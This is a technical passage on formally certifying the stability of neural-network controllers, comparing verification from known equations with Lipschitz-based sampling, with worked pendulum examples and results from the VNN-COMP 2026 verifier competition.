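Teams compare neural-network verifiers every year on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279. In one benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, each problem is to check whether a trained controller satisfies the Lyapunov condition on a random ring of states, where the Lyapunov function V lies between two given levels. Proving the condition for a whole level set would require rings that cover it.

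The "known model" in this benchmark is learned. Its designers replaced the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network fitted to them, because many verifiers cannot handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore covers only the fitted network. An engineer would still have to bound the network's error, as Zhou and colleagues did with Lipschitz constants, to extend the proof to the original equations, let alone to a real quadrotor.

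A companion benchmark, cersyve, covers safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. So the best tools now usually give a definite answer on small control problems with networks of this size.

The verification software can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT on the main track, 58 for nnenum, and one for α,β-CROWN. They name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal. The basic grid rule is much easier to audit because it makes only one comparison per sample, which anyone can repeat.

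### Certificates for reinforcement-learning policies

Training a controller and V together avoids having to find a V for an existing policy. A policy from reinforcement learning may work well even though its value function, the obvious candidate for V, sometimes rises for a step. A generalised Lyapunov condition allows such rises, requiring only that the average of V over the next M steps be below its present value. At least one of those M values must then be lower than the present one, and repeating the argument from the state where V is lower gives a decreasing sequence.

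One example is a system that takes (x₁, x₂) to (1.5x₂, 0.2x₁), with V = |x₁| + |x₂|. From (0, 1) it goes to (1.5, 0) and then to (0, 0.3). V rises from 1 to 1.5 before it falls to 0.3, so the ordinary condition fails. The average of V over the two steps is 0.9, which is below its starting value of 1, so the generalised condition holds at (0, 1). It also holds at every other state except the target.

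In 2025, Long, Cortés and Atanasov applied this idea to reinforcement-learning policies in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*. Their candidate is the value function plus a learned neural-network correction. As with the ordinary condition, evaluating the average along any number of simulated trajectories is only a test. A formal proof requires a verifier to bound the average over every state in the region.

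That proof is harder than a one-step proof. The verifier has to pass each box through the closed loop M times, and a Lipschitz bound grows to L_cl^M, which is about 9 for L_cl = 1.55 and five steps. V may also rise on the way, so a trajectory can leave a level set and come back, and the verifier has to show that the states in between are covered too.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Known equations | Samples and a Lipschitz constant |
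|---|---|---|
| What must be true | the equations, and the limits on parameters and disturbances | the constant, and the limit on measurement noise |
| What the proof covers | every state of the model in the region | every state of the sampled system in the region |
| What the bound uses | the size and sign of local slopes | the size of the steepest slope, overall or by region |
| Most state variables in a region-wide result | 8 for a Lyapunov function, 10 for contraction | 3 |
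| Experiments | none for the proof, some to find the parameters | 53 to 116,843 in the polynomial tests of Hsieh and colleagues |
| Computing time | under a second to 9.5 hours | under a second to 47 minutes, plus the experiments |
| If the assumption is wrong | the real system may be unstable although the model is stable | V may rise between samples |

The runs in the table did not test both methods on the same system, controller and region. Both methods were applied to a pendulum and to a robot that follows a circle, but the tasks differ. The pendulum that Hsieh and colleagues failed to certify is lighter than that of Wei and colleagues and has a far steeper controller. For the circle task, Hsieh and colleagues took 25 seconds on a path of radius 1, while Wei and colleagues took 1.9 seconds on a path of radius 10 with a different controller and a disturbance.

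Such a test would be easy to set up. For the pendulum of Wei and colleagues, gravity contributes at most 9.81 to the closed loop's Lipschitz constant and the controller at most 38, so the total is at most about 48. Hsieh and colleagues have certified a loop with a larger constant, 62. The closest to a matched comparison so far is the test of plain against higher-order bounds, which uses the same system, controller and V for both. But both versions use the equations, and the plain-bound version lacks the refinements of the best sample-based methods.

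### The case for the equations

The best argument for using a model is that the engineer usually needs one anyway, because a trustworthy Lipschitz constant is derived from the equations of physics. For example, an engineer who derives a bound from the fact that a pendulum's rod is at least half a metre long has already assumed the form of the pendulum equation. She could therefore verify the controller against that equation for every permitted length, which would use information that the Lipschitz constant leaves out.

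Suppose the pendulum follows x(t+1) = a·x + b·u, with a between 1 and 1.1 and b between 0.098 and 0.102. Under u = −5x, the next state is (a − 5b)·x, and a − 5b lies between 0.49 and 0.61. V therefore falls by at least 39% at every state, for every a and b in these ranges, and the proof needs no samples. The same ranges give a Lipschitz constant of 1.61 for the closed loop, which alone does not prove that V falls. Wei and colleagues describe how to extend their method to uncertain parameters in this way, by checking the extreme values or by splitting boxes in the parameters as well as the states.

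All the completed region-wide proofs from samples support this argument, since the researchers took the constant from equations they already had.

### The case for the samples

An engineer can reply that a model-based proof covers only the model's equations, so it misses anything they omit, and the verifier will not detect the omission. Samples from the real system reflect friction, wear and wiring errors even if nobody thought of them.

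If the motor delivers only a tenth of the torque in the model, the closed loop becomes 1.05x − 0.05x = x, and the pendulum stays at whatever lean it starts from. The model-based proof still gives a 45% fall in V per step. The Lipschitz constant of 1.55 remains a correct upper bound, and the first sample shows that V does not fall.

A careful engineer would also test the model against measurements and notice a fault this large. That test covers only the measured states, while the Lipschitz proof also covers the states between them.

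The advantage applies only if the samples come from the machine rather than a simulator, and if the Lipschitz constant L is correct. That the system never responds more steeply than L is an assumption about the physical world, just as an equation of motion is. A hinge that sticks over a narrow range of angles invalidates both proofs, because the equations omit the sticking and the resulting jump in behaviour has no finite Lipschitz constant.

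### Is a Lipschitz bound just a crude model?

In a sense, these methods do use a model, though a poor one. A set of observations and a constant L define a set of possible systems, namely every function that passes through the observations and never changes faster than L. The proof shows that V falls for all of them. Likewise, a model with an error bound defines a set of possible systems, and the proof has to cover every member.

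The two approaches differ in how likely their assumed set of systems is to contain the real one, and in whether that set is small enough to prove anything. The Lipschitz set is very large because it includes every pendulum that agrees with the data, across many lengths and masses, with smooth friction or a slightly flexible rod. Excluding all the unstable systems therefore takes many observations. An exact equation narrows the set to a single system, which makes the proof easy, but the equation is almost certainly wrong in some details.

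A Lipschitz bound can fairly be called a model, but neither it nor a set of equations with an error bound is always the more cautious assumption. Equations with a permitted error of 0.01 allow errors that are small but steep, such as 0.01·sin(1000x), and so include systems that a Lipschitz constant of L = 1.55 excludes. A system with the right slope and a constant offset of 0.05 satisfies the Lipschitz assumption but violates the error bound.

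### Known equations with a bounded remainder

The engineer does not have to choose between the two. She can use the equations for the part of the system she understands and a Lipschitz bound for the rest. Wei and colleagues stress that their framework "does not certify stability for an unknown model", but it can tolerate a limited error. Let K_x and K_u be Lipschitz constants of the difference between the true dynamics and the model, with respect to the state and the action. If the difference is zero at the target, its size under a controller with constant L_π is at most

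(K_x + K_u·L_π)·‖x‖

The verifier can treat this as the disturbance limit ε(x) and proceed as before.

The rough pendulum model x + 0.1u shows how much this helps. Under u = −5x, the model predicts 0.5x and the remainder has the constant 0.11, so the true next state is at most 0.61·|x| in size. V falls by at least 39% at every state, the same figure as with uncertain parameters, but now the unknown part can have any shape that respects the two constants. The proof needs no grid. It also needs no excluded ball around the target, because the permitted error shrinks to zero there.

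A large Lipschitz constant L_π for the controller weakens the result, because L_π multiplies every error in the modelled effect of the action. With the cart-pole controller's constant of 84, an error of K_u = 0.01 adds 0.84·‖x‖ to the error bound. If the model is also wrong at the target, perhaps because of a steady wind, the bound has a constant term and V is guaranteed to decrease only outside a ball around the target.

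### Neural copies of predictive controllers

Lipschitz bounds can also certify a controller that replaces another. At every step, model predictive control uses a model to plan a sequence of actions and applies only the first. Its long-established stability proofs use the optimal cost of the plan as the Lyapunov function. But solving an optimisation problem at every step can be too slow for a fast machine or a small processor, so engineers train a neural network to reproduce the planner's actions.

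The network's action is never exactly the planned one, so the engineer needs two results. One is that the original controller remains stable, or at least keeps the state near the target, if every action is wrong by at most η. The other is that the network's error stays below η at every state. Let e be the largest difference between network and planner at the sampled states, τ the covering radius, and L_net and L_mpc the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers. The second result follows if

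e + (L_net + L_mpc)·τ ≤ η

Suppose that the planner for the pendulum chooses u = −5x at leans up to 0.6, the network has a Lipschitz constant of 6, and their actions differ by at most 0.02 at samples with τ = 0.01. The network's action then differs from the planner's by at most 0.02 + (5 + 6) × 0.01 = 0.13 anywhere in that range, which shifts the next state by at most 0.013. V falls wherever 0.45·|x| exceeds 0.013, so the pendulum settles within about 0.029 of upright. This takes 60 samples, which come from running the planner on a computer and require no experiments on a real pendulum.

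The constants are also easier to obtain than those of a physical system. L_net follows from the network's weights. For linear dynamics with a quadratic cost and linear limits, the standard planner's action is continuous and piecewise linear, so L_mpc is the slope of the steepest piece. With nonlinear dynamics, the best action can jump, for example where the planner switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. No finite L_mpc exists at those states, so the engineer has to exclude them or change the planner.

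The number of planner runs still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, although the grid does not have to cover the actions. The Lipschitz argument also covers only the step from planner to network. The planner's own stability proof depends on its prediction model, so the network's guarantee does not account for effects missing from that model.
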